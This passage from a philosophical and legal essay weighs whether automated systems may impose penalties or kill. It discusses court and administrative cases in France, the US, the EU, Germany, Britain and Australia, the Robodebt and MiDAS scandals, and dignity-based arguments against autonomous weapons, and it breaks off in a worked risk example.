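France is stricter. The 1978 law, in the translation Huq gives, forbids any court decision "involving an appraisal of human conduct" from relying on automatic processing that describes someone's profile or personality. In April 2018, the National Assembly's law committee approved an updated wording, which Paula Forteza (2018), the member of parliament in charge of the bill, had proposed in *Amendement n° CL104*. Under her wording, such a decision may not be based on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of the person's personality.

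The next sentence of the amendment forbids making any other significant decision on the *sole* basis of automated processing. The sentence about courts omits "sole". Read literally, it would stop a French judge from basing a penalty on a score like the one COMPAS produces, even if she also considered the case carefully herself. In this respect it is stricter than Pfaff's position, which accepts software that advises a human.

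The French ban is also narrower than Pfaff's argument, because it applies only to programs that assess personality. Thomsen's sentencing program would mostly weigh what the burglar did, such as how much he took and whether he threatened anyone, so a court might decide that it did not assess his personality. The ban has had few tests, and in 2020 Huq found no sign that anyone had applied the original version to machine learning.

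French officials have much more freedom to automate decisions than French judges. activeMind.legal's *Automated decision-making under French data protection law* explains that administrative decisions about individuals are generally exempt from the prohibition, unless they use especially sensitive data. The authority must still give the people affected extra information. In 2018, France's Constitutional Council ruled that an administrative decision may not rest solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority checking and approving the changes. This would allow a fixed formula for housing benefit but not a system that kept relearning from new claims without these checks.

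American courts have approached the subject through the constitutional right to due process. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had seen his COMPAS scores. As Daly explains in *Artificial Administration in Action*, Loomis argued that the scores described a group of similar offenders and not him, and that he could not examine the scoring method because the company kept it secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge, partly because he could check the data that went into the scores. But it ruled that a score must not be the determinative factor in a sentence and that the judge must give reasons that independently support the sentence. It also required warnings, including one that some studies had suggested COMPAS might wrongly rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.

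The Wisconsin court thus asked judges to give their own reasons for each sentence, as Pfaff does. Daly describes the result as moral judgement informed by bureaucratic methods, and he doubts that the compromise will last, because people tend to defer to machines. A judge can also meet the requirement by writing a paragraph about the seriousness of the crime, even if she would not have chosen the sentence without the score.

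The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, deals with courts more directly. It classes AI systems that help judges to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case, as "high-risk". This does not ban them. It means that their makers and users must meet extra requirements, including human oversight. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of where the line falls:

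| What the AI system does for a court | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment, including the reasoning | Yes |
| Drafts decisions in small claims or orders to pay an undisputed debt | Yes |
| Suggests how precedents apply to the facts of a case | Yes |
| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists facts it has not addressed | No |
| Transcribes hearings | No |
| Assigns cases to judges by workload and specialism | No |

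The system that checks a finished draft could serve Pfaff's purposes well. If a judge had overlooked a letter saying that a thief stole to pay for his mother's medicine, the system might point it out and let her decide how much weight to give it.

*Recital 61* of the Act states that AI may support judges but must not replace them, and that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals guide how courts interpret a law but do not impose duties. The binding rules for high-risk systems in courts are not yet in effect. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

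### Penalties and bills that a computer may issue

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue a decision entirely by machine if a specific law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor room for its own assessment. For example, a computer may calculate a tax that depends only on a car's engine and emissions, but it may not decide whether to order someone to demolish an illegal garage, because an official could reasonably decide either way. The Act does not cover prosecutions, even for minor offences.

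Germany's tax code lets tax offices issue fully automated assessments, but the tax return has a field where the taxpayer can write something in her own words. If she uses it, an official has to look at her return. She does not have to guess which facts the program counts, and a human considers her reason before the decision is made. This meets Pfaff's complaint about "pre-determined" judgements more fully than a right of appeal, which brings in a human only after the decision, and it places almost no burden on the millions of people who have nothing to add.

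Britain lets computers impose penalties. Someone whose tax return is more than three months late can owe £10 a day for up to 90 days if the tax authority, HMRC, "decides" that the penalty is payable. Keith Donaldson challenged his penalty, arguing that nobody had made a decision about him. HMRC had decided in 2010 that everyone who was this late would pay, and its computers applied that policy to each taxpayer. In 2016 the Court of Appeal held that the general decision was enough.

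Other penalties caused more trouble because the statutes required an "officer" to impose them. In 2017 a judge of the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, cancelled a late-filing penalty against a company called Khan Properties because a computer, not an officer, had determined it. Other taxpayers used the same argument against automated notices telling them to file a return. The Upper Tribunal sided with HMRC in one such case in December 2019. Parliament settled the matter in section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, which lets HMRC do by computer anything that tax law allows an officer to do. This is treated as always having been the law, except for taxpayers who had won on the point before 11 March 2020.

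None of these taxpayers seems to have suffered the wrong that Pfaff describes. A late-filing penalty depends on the date a return arrived and carries little condemnation. Only the question of whether the taxpayer had a good excuse, such as a stay in hospital, depends on her as a person, and she can put her excuse to an HMRC official and then to a tribunal. The cases support the narrower version of the consequence premise, on which only penalties that condemn must come from a moral agent. They also show that the word "officer" is a weak protection, since Parliament could remove its effect in one section and backdate the change.

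### Whether a decision needs a mind

An Australian case concerned whether a machine's output can be a decision. In 2014 a taxpayer named Pintarich, who owed the tax office money plus interest, received a letter saying he could settle the debt by paying about A$839,000 by a certain date. He paid on time, but the tax office then demanded more interest, explaining that an official had used a computer template to produce the letter and had never decided to waive the interest.

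In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office that there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on. They held that a decision normally requires somebody to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it outwardly, and nobody had reached the conclusion stated in the letter. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He thought that the legal concept of a decision had to keep up with governments' increasing use of automated systems, and that people should be able to rely on the output of those systems.

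The majority's view resembles Pfaff's in making a mind essential, but here it harmed the person it might have protected. The government sent an official letter, then avoided being bound by it by pointing out that no human had meant it. Applied to penalties, the same rule would help people, because a fine that no official had considered would not count. But a state that can choose when to automate could then avoid being bound by its promises, while Parliament validated its automated penalties, as happened in Britain. A fairer rule would let citizens hold the state to promises it makes by machine and still ask for a human when it penalises them by machine.

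### Robodebt and MiDAS

Australia also provides the best-known example of a government pursuing people by computer. From 2015 its welfare department used a scheme that the public came to call Robodebt to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only yearly income, so the scheme divided the yearly figure by 26. The problem is easy to see with a student who earned A$26,000 by working full-time for half the year and claimed benefits, quite properly, in the other half, when she earned nothing:

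A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.

The calculation made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight when she had truthfully reported no earnings. She then had to prove her innocence, perhaps with payslips from years before. If she did not reply, the department could demand the money and often added a 10% recovery fee.

The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on this averaging was unlawful. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it recorded that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further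 A$475 million.

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a system it introduced in October 2013 to detect fraud. The system compared what claimants had reported with their employers' records, and sometimes spread wages evenly over weeks in which the person had not worked. If the figures didn't match, it sent multiple-choice questions, often to an online account the claimant no longer checked. Anyone who failed to answer within ten days could receive a finding of fraud, which meant repaying the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times their value.

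The agency later reviewed about two years of its fraud findings. It concluded that 85% of the 40,195 made entirely by MiDAS were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which employees had played some part. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

Both scandals are mainly about error. The student's complaint is that she owed nothing, and it would be just as strong if a clerk had sent the demand. People designed the averaging and kept using it after the warnings, so better software would not have helped unless someone had also given it a lawful task. Daly similarly calls Robodebt a straightforward failure to respect the norms of administrative justice.

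If MiDAS had never made a mistake, nearly everything that made it a scandal would disappear, but the wrong that Pfaff alleges would remain. There could still be a case like that of a father who lied about his wages because his heating had broken in January, and who received the maximum penalty before anyone had asked him why. If Pfaff is right, he has some grounds for complaint, but neither scandal is evidence of how serious they are.

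MiDAS comes closer to Pfaff's concern than Robodebt because a finding of fraud is a judgement that someone deceived the state on purpose, whereas a demand to repay an overpayment involves no judgement about the person. MiDAS inferred that intent from mismatched figures and unanswered messages. A person making the same accusation might have wondered whether the claimant had simply not seen the message. But the employees who took part in those 22,589 cases still accused thousands of innocent people, so having a human somewhere in the process was not enough.

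### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

Huq, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, doubts that people should have a right to a human decision at all. His article is about governments that use machine learning to hand out benefits or to coerce people. He considers four grounds for the right:

- Machines may be less accurate across the whole population.
- People have an interest in taking part in decisions about them and in receiving reasons.
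- Machine decisions may be poorly reasoned or may not treat people as individuals.
- Machine decisions may have harmful side effects for society, for instance by shifting power.

He concludes that none of them justifies the right in general. He argues, in part, that human and machine decisions differ less sharply than people suppose. People choose what a program should predict and which data it learns from, so humans take part in both kinds of decision, and the real disagreement is about when they do.

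He also notes that insisting on human decision-makers can do harm. The city of Flint, Michigan, had a program that predicted very effectively which homes had dangerous water pipes. In 2018 the city dropped it under pressure from residents, and the people who then made the decisions found far fewer bad pipes. On the other side, he cites the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost the chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. She was cleared only when one conscientious person looked into it.

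Huq proposes that people should instead have a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which they could enforce in court and which would include protections for privacy, equality and due process. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if its predictions match what happens. For example, of every hundred people given a 30% chance of missing their trial, about thirty miss it. Huq's right would require more than this, but the basic idea is the same. If a machine makes bad decisions, the remedy is to make the state use a good one.

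Huq's proposal would have done more for the victims of MiDAS than a right to a human decision, given how often the agency's employees were wrong. It would also have helped Taylor, who needed an accurate background check more than sympathy. His proposal is better for mistakes of this kind.

One reply is that a well-calibrated decision does not help someone whose complaint is not about a mistake. A burglar whom a program correctly sentenced to eighteen months has already had such a decision. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, argued in 2019 that those who judge should also be liable to be judged, as jurors are. A juror who convicts her neighbour of theft knows that she could one day be tried herself, and making a program more accurate would not put it in that position.

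Pfaff could also accept Huq's point about timing and use it to argue against him. The engineer who chose the data for a sentencing program took part in the burglar's sentence, but she did so before the burglary. If treating the burglar as a person means weighing reasons that concern him in particular, someone has to take part after the facts of his case exist.

Huq leaves more room for this than his title suggests. He thinks that machines should not make "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments", and that they cannot feasibly decide many matters now decided at trial. He would let them make the predictions that courts use for bail and sentencing. He also suggests that the American right to a jury might exclude machines, because if a judge may not take the jury's place, a machine presumably may not either. On his view, a program could estimate how likely the burglar is to offend again,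 but a human would still have to decide how much blame he deserves.

Those two tasks may be hard to keep apart. A judge who gives a burglar two years for the crime and a third year because of his risk score has let the program's output determine one year of his sentence. She can say that she chose to rely on the score, but unless she has some way to question it, her choice resembles the bank's in the SCHUFA case.

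### What AI judges and arbitrators may decide

In 2019 news outlets around the world reported that Estonia was building a "robot judge" for claims under €7,000, which Estonia's justice ministry denied in 2022. China has used AI in its courts more widely than most countries, for tasks such as finding similar cases and flagging unusual sentences, but its Supreme People's Court instructed in December 2022 that AI must never make rulings in place of judges, however far the technology develops. In the EU, AI systems may draft decisions for judges, including in small claims, but *Recital 61* of the AI Act calls for a human to make the final decision.

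Machines are more likely to start deciding cases in arbitration, because the parties to a contract can choose who settles their disputes. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to resolve on documents alone. It analyses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, corrects if necessary and signs. In domestic cases in France, a machine cannot replace the human arbitrator, because Article 1450 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person to fill that role.

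A British law, the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022, comes nearest to conviction by machine. It provides for automatic online convictions for minor offences that cannot lead to prison, once ministers have specified which ones. The government's examples included travelling by train without a ticket and fishing without a licence. The defendant reads the evidence on a website, pleads guilty and agrees to a fixed penalty, and the system convicts and fines him without a magistrate considering the case. He can choose to have a magistrate hear the case instead, and a court can later set aside an unjust conviction.

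The fare dodger receives a criminal conviction, which condemns him in a way that a late-filing penalty does not. But he has admitted what he did, and he chose the website over a courtroom, perhaps to avoid losing a day's pay. It would be odd to overrule that choice in the name of respecting him. The harder case is a defendant who had a good excuse but pleaded guilty because it was quicker. A magistrate might have asked why he had no ticket, but nothing in the online process would prompt that question.

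## Killing by machine and human dignity

Pfaff claims in The Strategy Bridge that if machine penalties seem wrong, machine killing seems "even more wrong". This is plausible because a court can set aside a website's unjust conviction of a fare dodger but can do nothing for a man whom an autonomous weapon has killed by mistake. However, a greater harm is not always a greater wrong. A surgeon who opens a patient's chest injures him more than a stranger who slaps him, but only the stranger wrongs him. Killing by machine is the worse wrong only if whatever makes the penalty wrong also applies to the killing.

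### From penalties to killing

The claim that penalties must come from a moral agent was most plausible for penalties that condemn someone. Killing in war usually does not condemn the person killed, and enemy soldiers get no trial because there is no crime to try them for. The argument for a human judge therefore does not automatically apply to war.

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, follows the political theorist Michael Walzer in holding that combatants have no moral claim against enemy attack. A soldier often dies simply because he is a soldier and is in the wrong place. If the same justification covers everyone in uniform, officials could perhaps work it out in advance and let a machine apply it, as councils do with parking fines.

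A camera can easily detect a car in a disabled bay, but it is much harder to tell whether a farmer with a rifle is a fighter. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2019) summarises the Red Cross guidelines, which allow an army to target a civilian who joins in the fighting only if his actions directly cause enough military harm and are meant to help one side against the other. A council also expects every driver in the bay to pay, whereas the law allows an army to kill enemy soldiers without requiring it to, so somebody still has to decide whether to kill them.

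Pfaff draws on the legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti for a test of how a state may treat foreigners: it should not use a weapon abroad if it would refuse to use it at home. Taken literally, the test rules out too much. No government would shell one of its own suburbs to kill a bank robber, but that does not make shelling an enemy fort unjust. Pfaff recognizes the problem and allows that a state might keep these weapons off its streets in peacetime but use them at home during a war because they are less lethal.

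The test works better, and guards well against double standards, if it compares two wartime cases. Suppose invaders hold a town with 20,000 of the country's own citizens still inside. If the government would send in infantry but not autonomous weapons, it presumably thinks the weapons are too dangerous for the residents. In that case, it should not send them into an enemy town either.

The test mostly measures how far a government trusts the weapon's aim, though, and a weapon can also pass because the government treats its own people badly. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, warned in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that states might use such weapons to suppress demonstrations. Pfaff accepts that states often use their own citizens as mere means, so he adds that the standard a state applies at home must itself respect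 persons. He then needs an account of respect that does not depend on the test.

The test is even less useful for enemy soldiers, who usually have no counterpart at home. If a machine wrongs a soldier by killing him when the army may lawfully do so, there must be some other reason, and critics usually appeal to human dignity. Dignity in this sense is the worth or standing that people have simply because they are human. But people use the word in conflicting ways. As Sharkey notes, they say that concentration camps robbed prisoners of their dignity, but also that nobody can take a person's dignity away.

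### Asaro on the authority to kill

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, made an early case for a ban in 2012. He did not rest it on the mistakes that machines make. Sharkey explains that he would keep machines from killing even if they could meet every requirement of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which tells armies to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. His argument runs roughly like this:

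1. Before killing anyone, an attacker has a duty to consider whether the killing is justified.
2. An officer can pass on the authority to kill only to someone who can take on that duty.
3. Only a human being can take it on, because it involves interpreting the law, weighing lives and answering for the result.
4. Nobody can therefore give a machine the authority to kill.

Armies already delegate the authority to kill, from generals down to privates, but each person who receives it can answer for using it. Asaro contrasts the rules of war with the rules of chess, which need no interpretation. That contrast is much less persuasive now that language models routinely interpret rules, so his case depends mainly on the duty to consider the person who may be killed. A juror who convicts by tossing a coin fails in her duty even if the defendant is guilty. For Asaro, an army fails similarly if it kills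 the right man without anyone considering him.

Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, objects that soldiers have killed one another for thousands of years without giving their victims a reason, and that the law has never required them to. A retreating army may even legally destroy supplies that its own civilians need to survive, if military necessity requires it, without explaining why. These examples show that an attacker need not tell the victim the reason for an attack, but Asaro can reply that the attacker must still have one.

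Saxon's better objection is that dignity depends on how people are treated and why, not on "who or what is treating us". He points out that an international tribunal ruled in 2001 that murder does not in itself amount to the separate war crime of outrages upon personal dignity, which judges have applied to acts such as forcing prisoners to dance naked on a table. Germany's Constitutional Court took a different view in 2006, calling human life the vital basis of human dignity. The rulings are weak evidence for either side, because neither was about machines and courts have practical reasons to keep crimes distinct.

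Asaro faces a more serious difficulty, the same one that artillery raised for Pfaff. An officer who sends a weapon to attack every enemy soldier in a valley has considered those soldiers' lives about as much as an officer who orders artillery to shell the valley. If Asaro condemns both, he is objecting to killing people without considering them individually, which armies did long before they had software.

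### Heyns and the history of dying in war

Heyns took up Asaro's argument in his report to the UN Human Rights Council, starting from an assumption very like Pfaff's. Most legal and moral codes, he wrote, assume that humans should make decisions that will take a life or have other grave consequences. People let machines act as line umpires in sport but not as judges, and courts are reluctant to try defendants who are absent. He treated the matter as overriding because, if it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide whom to kill, no amount of technical skill can make it right.

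He believed that a human being has to make the decision to kill and feel the loss of each life. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should not have power over life and death. He took seriously the fear that armies would use robots as "mechanized pesticide". He also worried that machines built to meet the minimum standard for soldiers would never exceed it, while soldiers do when they show compassion.

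Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, found this line of criticism "almost bizarre". He says in his book *Army of None* (2018), in a passage Pfaff quotes in The Strategy Bridge, that no tradition gives enemies "the right to die a dignified death in war". He is surely right about the history. Saxton (2016), in *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?*, asks whether infantrymen killed by machine guns in the mud of the First World War died with more dignity than future soldiers killed by an autonomous machine gun would.

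Pfaff answers that Scharre has missed the point, because the complaint is about how the person killed is treated, not about whether a robot's bullet is a worse way to die. Two patients might die waiting for a kidney, one because the doctor gave it to somebody who needed it more, and the other because the doctor passed him over without opening his file. Both die of the same thing, but the second man's family has a complaint about how the doctor treated him. This is a good answer if soldiers owe their enemies similar consideration, but Scharre could say that soldiers have never thought they did.

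The idea of dignity is also younger than many people assume. In The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker draws on the philosopher Remy Debes to point out that the English word had hardly any of its modern moral meaning before 1850, and that campaigners against slavery rarely used it in that sense. This should not trouble Heyns much, because those campaigners were protesting against a real wrong, whatever they called it.

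Landmines seem to give Heyns a precedent, since they kill without anyone deciding to at the time, and he says this was one reason for banning them. His report also gives the more familiar reason, that such weapons have indiscriminate effects and needlessly harm civilians. The 1997 treaty banned only mines meant for people and left mines meant for vehicles legal, although these too can kill without anyone deciding to at the time. Most governments were evidently more worried about harm to civilians than about who makes the decision to kill.

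Scharre's objection is about how enemies die, so it does not affect Heyns's claim that people who decide to kill should feel the weight of that decision. Heyns suggests that the leaders who made the main military decisions in the world wars founded the United Nations partly because they had felt this weight. That is possible, but many of the people who had felt the weight of the first war went on to fight the second.

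### Treating a person as an object

Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn (2013) argued from Kant's principle that nobody should treat a human being as a mere thing. They accept that machines sometimes kill people by accident, as when a factory press crushes a worker, but they say that to program a robot to kill a human is "to treat a rational being as if it were ...". Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, quotes them on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

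Pop asks why being killed by an autonomous weapon in particular would violate human dignity. For Kant, people have dignity because they can govern their actions by moral principles, and death ends that capacity whether a rifle or a robot causes it. She then considers the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's view that modern societies give everyone the respect they once reserved for the nobility. On this view, being killed by something of lower rank might be an insult. Pop objects that a virus would then violate the dignity of everyone it killed.

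That objection seems weak, because nobody normally chooses a virus to kill someone. The Romans threw condemned slaves to wild animals and usually spared citizens that death. They understood that choosing an animal to do the killing conveyed something about the victim. The meaning of that choice depended on Roman customs, however, so this version of the argument, like Sparrow's, rests on an insult that may fade as customs change.

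Leveringhaus doubts that the machine makes the decision that matters. He imagines a programmer called Tam who instructs a weapon to find and kill enemy combatants. Tam has decided that combatants will die, and the weapon only selects which ones. Someone who fires a mortar at enemy positions doesn't choose which soldiers die either, and nobody may ever know why the shell killed one soldier and not the one next to him. Leveringhaus sees no reason why it should be more insulting to be selected by software than to be hit by the shell.

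Someone might reply that the man with the mortar, unlike a machine, understands the value of a life. Leveringhaus answers with the example of the NATO pilots who bombed Serbian targets during the Kosovo war. They released their bombs over a set of coordinates from 15,000 feet, and he doubts that they were thinking mainly about the value of human life. He concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of them do.

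Johnson and Axinn's underlying objection may be to contempt for the people killed. The philosopher Kahn illustrates this with an example in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022). If a university used a robot to clear a derelict building of vermin that carry a deadly disease, few people would mind the robot deciding which animals to kill. Many would strongly object if the building were full of enemy soldiers instead, perhaps because sending the robot would treat the soldiers like vermin.

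Kahn grants this, but he does not think it settles what an officer should do. He considers contempt for enemy soldiers a less basic violation of dignity than torture, slavery or failing to spare civilians. If an officer's only available troops were likely to attack civilians, Kahn thinks respect for dignity could require her to send a more discriminating machine instead. His ranking is reasonable, and it means that dignity can count in favour of these weapons, although the contempt still matters when it does.

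### The duty to use discretion

In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) argue from the law that governs officials. They regard modern war as a state's use of executive power against individuals. Officials who hold such power at home have a duty to use their discretion properly, and Lieblich and Benvenisti think the same duty applies in war.

Suppose a housing officer can make exceptions but turns away a pregnant woman because her office refuses everyone from outside the borough. If she never considered making an exception, she has breached the duty, even if refusing was the right decision. Many lawyers would accept this without any theory of dignity, and it is very close to Pfaff's claim that a machine's judgement can be wrong even when it is correct. A state that sends out an autonomous weapon resembles the housing officer, because it decides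 what to do before it knows who will be there. On a similar principle, German law lets a computer issue an official decision only if the authority has no discretion.

Soldiers have a great deal of discretion. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) stresses that the law of war permits force against legitimate targets but does not require it, so people can act better than the law demands. On this basis, it argues against autonomous weapons, even if they follow the rules better than humans do. Shany and Shereshevsky, in *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, observe that experts have devoted much of their attention to whether the weapons can follow the rules at all.

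Saxon collects examples of soldiers who held back. In December 1862, Confederate troops repelled a Union attack at Fredericksburg, Virginia, but did not counter-attack the weakened enemy. A Confederate officer later said they had not wanted more bloodshed. In 1871, a Prussian officer outside Paris had orders to shoot angry civilians as a last resort, but chose to go out and hit some of them with the flat of his sabre instead. Both stories come from memoirs by men who were there and may flatter their writers, but there are many similar stories.

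Leveringhaus centres his argument on this capacity to refuse. Once an autonomous weapon has picked a target, it will carry out its program, so nobody can revise the decision to kill. He argues that even when people are allowed to kill someone, it can be better not to, out of pity or mercy. He does not say that being unable to revise the decision violates the target's rights.

Saxton would reply that mercy in war deserves praise but is not a duty, especially when it endangers a soldier's own side. If the enemy has no right to mercy, a machine that shows none apparently denies him nothing he is owed. But a person can have a right to be considered for something without having a right to get it. A job applicant with no right to the job can still fairly complain if the manager throws away her application unread.

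It is harder to explain why an enemy soldier should have even that complaint. The pregnant woman lives under the housing officer's authority and can expect to be taken into account, but a soldier does not live under the authority of the state he is fighting. The duty is therefore very plausible at a checkpoint in an occupied city, or for an intelligence service that has watched one man for three weeks before deciding whether to kill him. It is much less plausible in a tank battle, where neither side has time to consider whether a particular crew deserves mercy.

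A future weapon might also have some discretion. A language model could detect that a man is using his rifle as a crutch, and its makers could program it to hold fire in such cases, but they would be choosing in advance how merciful it should be. An army would also be unlikely to buy a weapon that might stop obeying lawful orders because it had seen enough killing, which is roughly what the Confederate officer said his side had done.

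The comparison with artillery is a weaker objection to this version of the dignity argument than to the others, because discretion comes in degrees. Leveringhaus thought that either all impersonal killing offends against dignity or none does, but defenders of this version can object strongly to a minefield and only mildly to an artillery barrage.

### The dignity of those who give up the decision

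Saxon thinks killing by machine violates the dignity of the people who hand over the decision. He rejects Asaro's view that it violates the dignity of the person killed. Humans develop good judgement by making difficult choices and reflecting on them. Saxon expects autonomous weapons to fight so fast that nobody can follow their decisions or step in to stop a bad one. The officers in charge would then lose the chance to use and develop their judgement, both of which he counts as part of human dignity.

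He is concerned with decisions that require people to weigh conflicting values, and does not object to machines that follow mechanical rules, such as an autopilot that holds a plane at a certain altitude. He accepts that more people may sometimes die if human soldiers make the decisions about conflicting values, but he would still leave those decisions to them except in extraordinary circumstances. According to Sharkey, Heyns later made the related claim that using such weapons also compromises the dignity of the people in whose name an army kills, because they lose the opportunity to make a moral decision.

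The worry about judgement is plausible, since people get worse at things they stop doing. It is less clear that anyone's dignity suffers. A general who decides after long thought to use autonomous weapons has exercised her judgement, and a soldier may be grateful that he never had to make a choice that would have given him nightmares. Saxon recognises that the weapons could spare soldiers bitter memories, though he notes that Japanese veterans of the Second World War credit their own with keeping their country at peace.

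Saxon's version also seems to overlook the main victim. If a weapon kills a man who was trying to surrender, it would be strange to say that the person it wronged was the officer who missed an opportunity to think. Saxon does give armies a good reason to keep their officers practised at deciding, because an officer who has lost her judgement cannot use discretion well on anybody's behalf.

### Whether these weapons are a special case

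Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, supports a ban on autonomous weapons but does not think dignity is the best argument for one. She concludes that the weapons do offend against human dignity, but are not unique in this. Some people would say the same of all war, and others of any weapon that causes extreme suffering, such as a chemical weapon. She discusses the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who thinks autonomous weapons could fill civilians with enough dread to violate their dignity, but a remote-controlled drone overhead might frighten them just as much.

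Sharkey also thinks the word "dignity" is too vague to base a ban on. When scientists threatened to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, its president promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. That might rule out research on only those weapons, or all military research. Sharkey finds it more convincing to argue that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. This argument is clearer, but it weakens as machines get better at telling them apart. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* instead advises campaigners to put human dignity first.

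Sharkey's finding does not refute the dignity argument, because killing by machine can be wrong even if other kinds of killing are wrong for the same reason. But it raises a difficulty for anyone who makes that argument and accepts the weapons that armies already have. On a broad definition, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), autonomous weapons include missiles that home in on enemy radar, some anti-armour weapons and many munitions that circle an area looking for a target. If killing without a human decision about each target always violates dignity, then a missile that destroys a radar station violates the dignity of the operators inside, yet few people have objected to such missiles for that reason.

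The version based on discretion survives these objections best, though in a modest form. It holds that a person has a serious complaint if a state had the time and information to consider whether to kill him but left the decision to a machine. Its defenders do not have to show that dying by machine is uniquely degrading, and they can object to minefields on the same grounds. The argument probably cannot justify an absolute ban, because other considerations may outweigh the complaint. Leveringhaus accepts this about his own argument. He thinks replacing human soldiers is a real loss, and that anyone who wants to do it must show a large humanitarian gain.

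This partly supports Pfaff's claim that killing by machine is "even more wrong" than punishing by machine. It can be worse when the state has been watching one man for weeks, because the state could have considered him and the mistake would be permanent. The claim is much harder to defend in the tank battle, where a human gunner would not have considered the other crew either.

Baker raises a practical problem in The Strategy Bridge. He expects armies to prefer weapons that can switch between autonomous and remote control. When such a weapon kills somebody, only the person who set the switch may know whether a machine made the decision, so the public could say only that the weapon might have violated the victim's dignity. Baker admits that an undetected violation is still a violation, as when a peeping Tom is never caught. Investigators could also find out more than the public can. Heyns's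 report to the UN Human Rights Council tentatively suggested fitting the weapons with recorders and reviewing all the footage whenever they killed someone.

### Who holds the dignity view now

The dignity view has support beyond philosophy. In 2019 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines with the power to take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant", in a statement that Leveringhaus quotes and criticises. Human Rights Watch has argued for years that a machine cannot respect the value of the life it takes. Pop notes on the ICRC blog that some governments, including Chile and Costa Rica, have made similar arguments at the UN's talks on these weapons. Baker found, however, that as of 2018 China's written submissions contained essentially all the usual objections except the one about dignity.

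Pope Leo XIV has since devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI, according to Newsweek's *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (November 2026). On 30 October 2026 he told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also warned them that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility.

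The Pope mentioned freedom as well as life, so he covered both of Pfaff's cases, the prison sentence and the killing. But "oversight" may be a weaker requirement than Pfaff, Asaro or Heyns wanted. An officer who watches twenty weapons on a screen and can stop any of them is overseeing them, even if she never looks at the man one of them is about to kill.

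## The reply that machines may treat people better

Pfaff accepts autonomous weapons because he thinks they could make war safer for the people caught up in it. Suppose frightened or exhausted soldiers sometimes fire on a family's car at a checkpoint, and a machine would not. The family has an obvious reason to prefer the machine. Pfaff also says that a state using such a machine shows the family respect, even though no human decides whether to fire on them.

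### Applbaum's principle

Pfaff uses an idea from Arthur Applbaum to argue from safety to respect. In The Strategy Bridge, he quotes Applbaum's view that people guided by a general principle act for someone's sake if it "sometimes is to a person's advantage and never is to that person's disadvantage". For example, a school that lets pupils resit an exam and keep the better mark can say it adopted the rule for the sake of each pupil, because some gain and none loses. Pfaff adds in a note that such a change can count as fair even without people's consent, which matters because armies don't ask enemy villagers for consent.

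*Ethics for Adversaries* (Applbaum 2000) examines lawyers, politicians and others who harm people as part of their jobs and say that the system works out for the best. Applbaum thinks they confuse the claim that a practice does more good than harm with the much stronger claim that it leaves nobody worse off on balance. He holds that a harmful practice needs a reason that each person it burdens could reasonably accept. A strategist who smears her candidate's opponent might be able to show that the voters gain more than the opponent loses, but the opponent has no reason to accept that as a justification.

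Pfaff's argument depends on the claim that a more precise weapon puts nobody at more risk than before. If that is true, he thinks states are "at least permitted, if not obligated" to use it.

### A worked example

Imagine that 1,000 civilians live in a town that an army is about to attack. If human soldiers do the firing, each civilian has a 1% chance of dying. The army could send one of two machines instead:

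| Who fires | Civilians | Risk to each | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human soldiers | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Machine A | 1,000 | 0.6% | 6 |
| Machine B | 900 | 0.4% | 3.6 |
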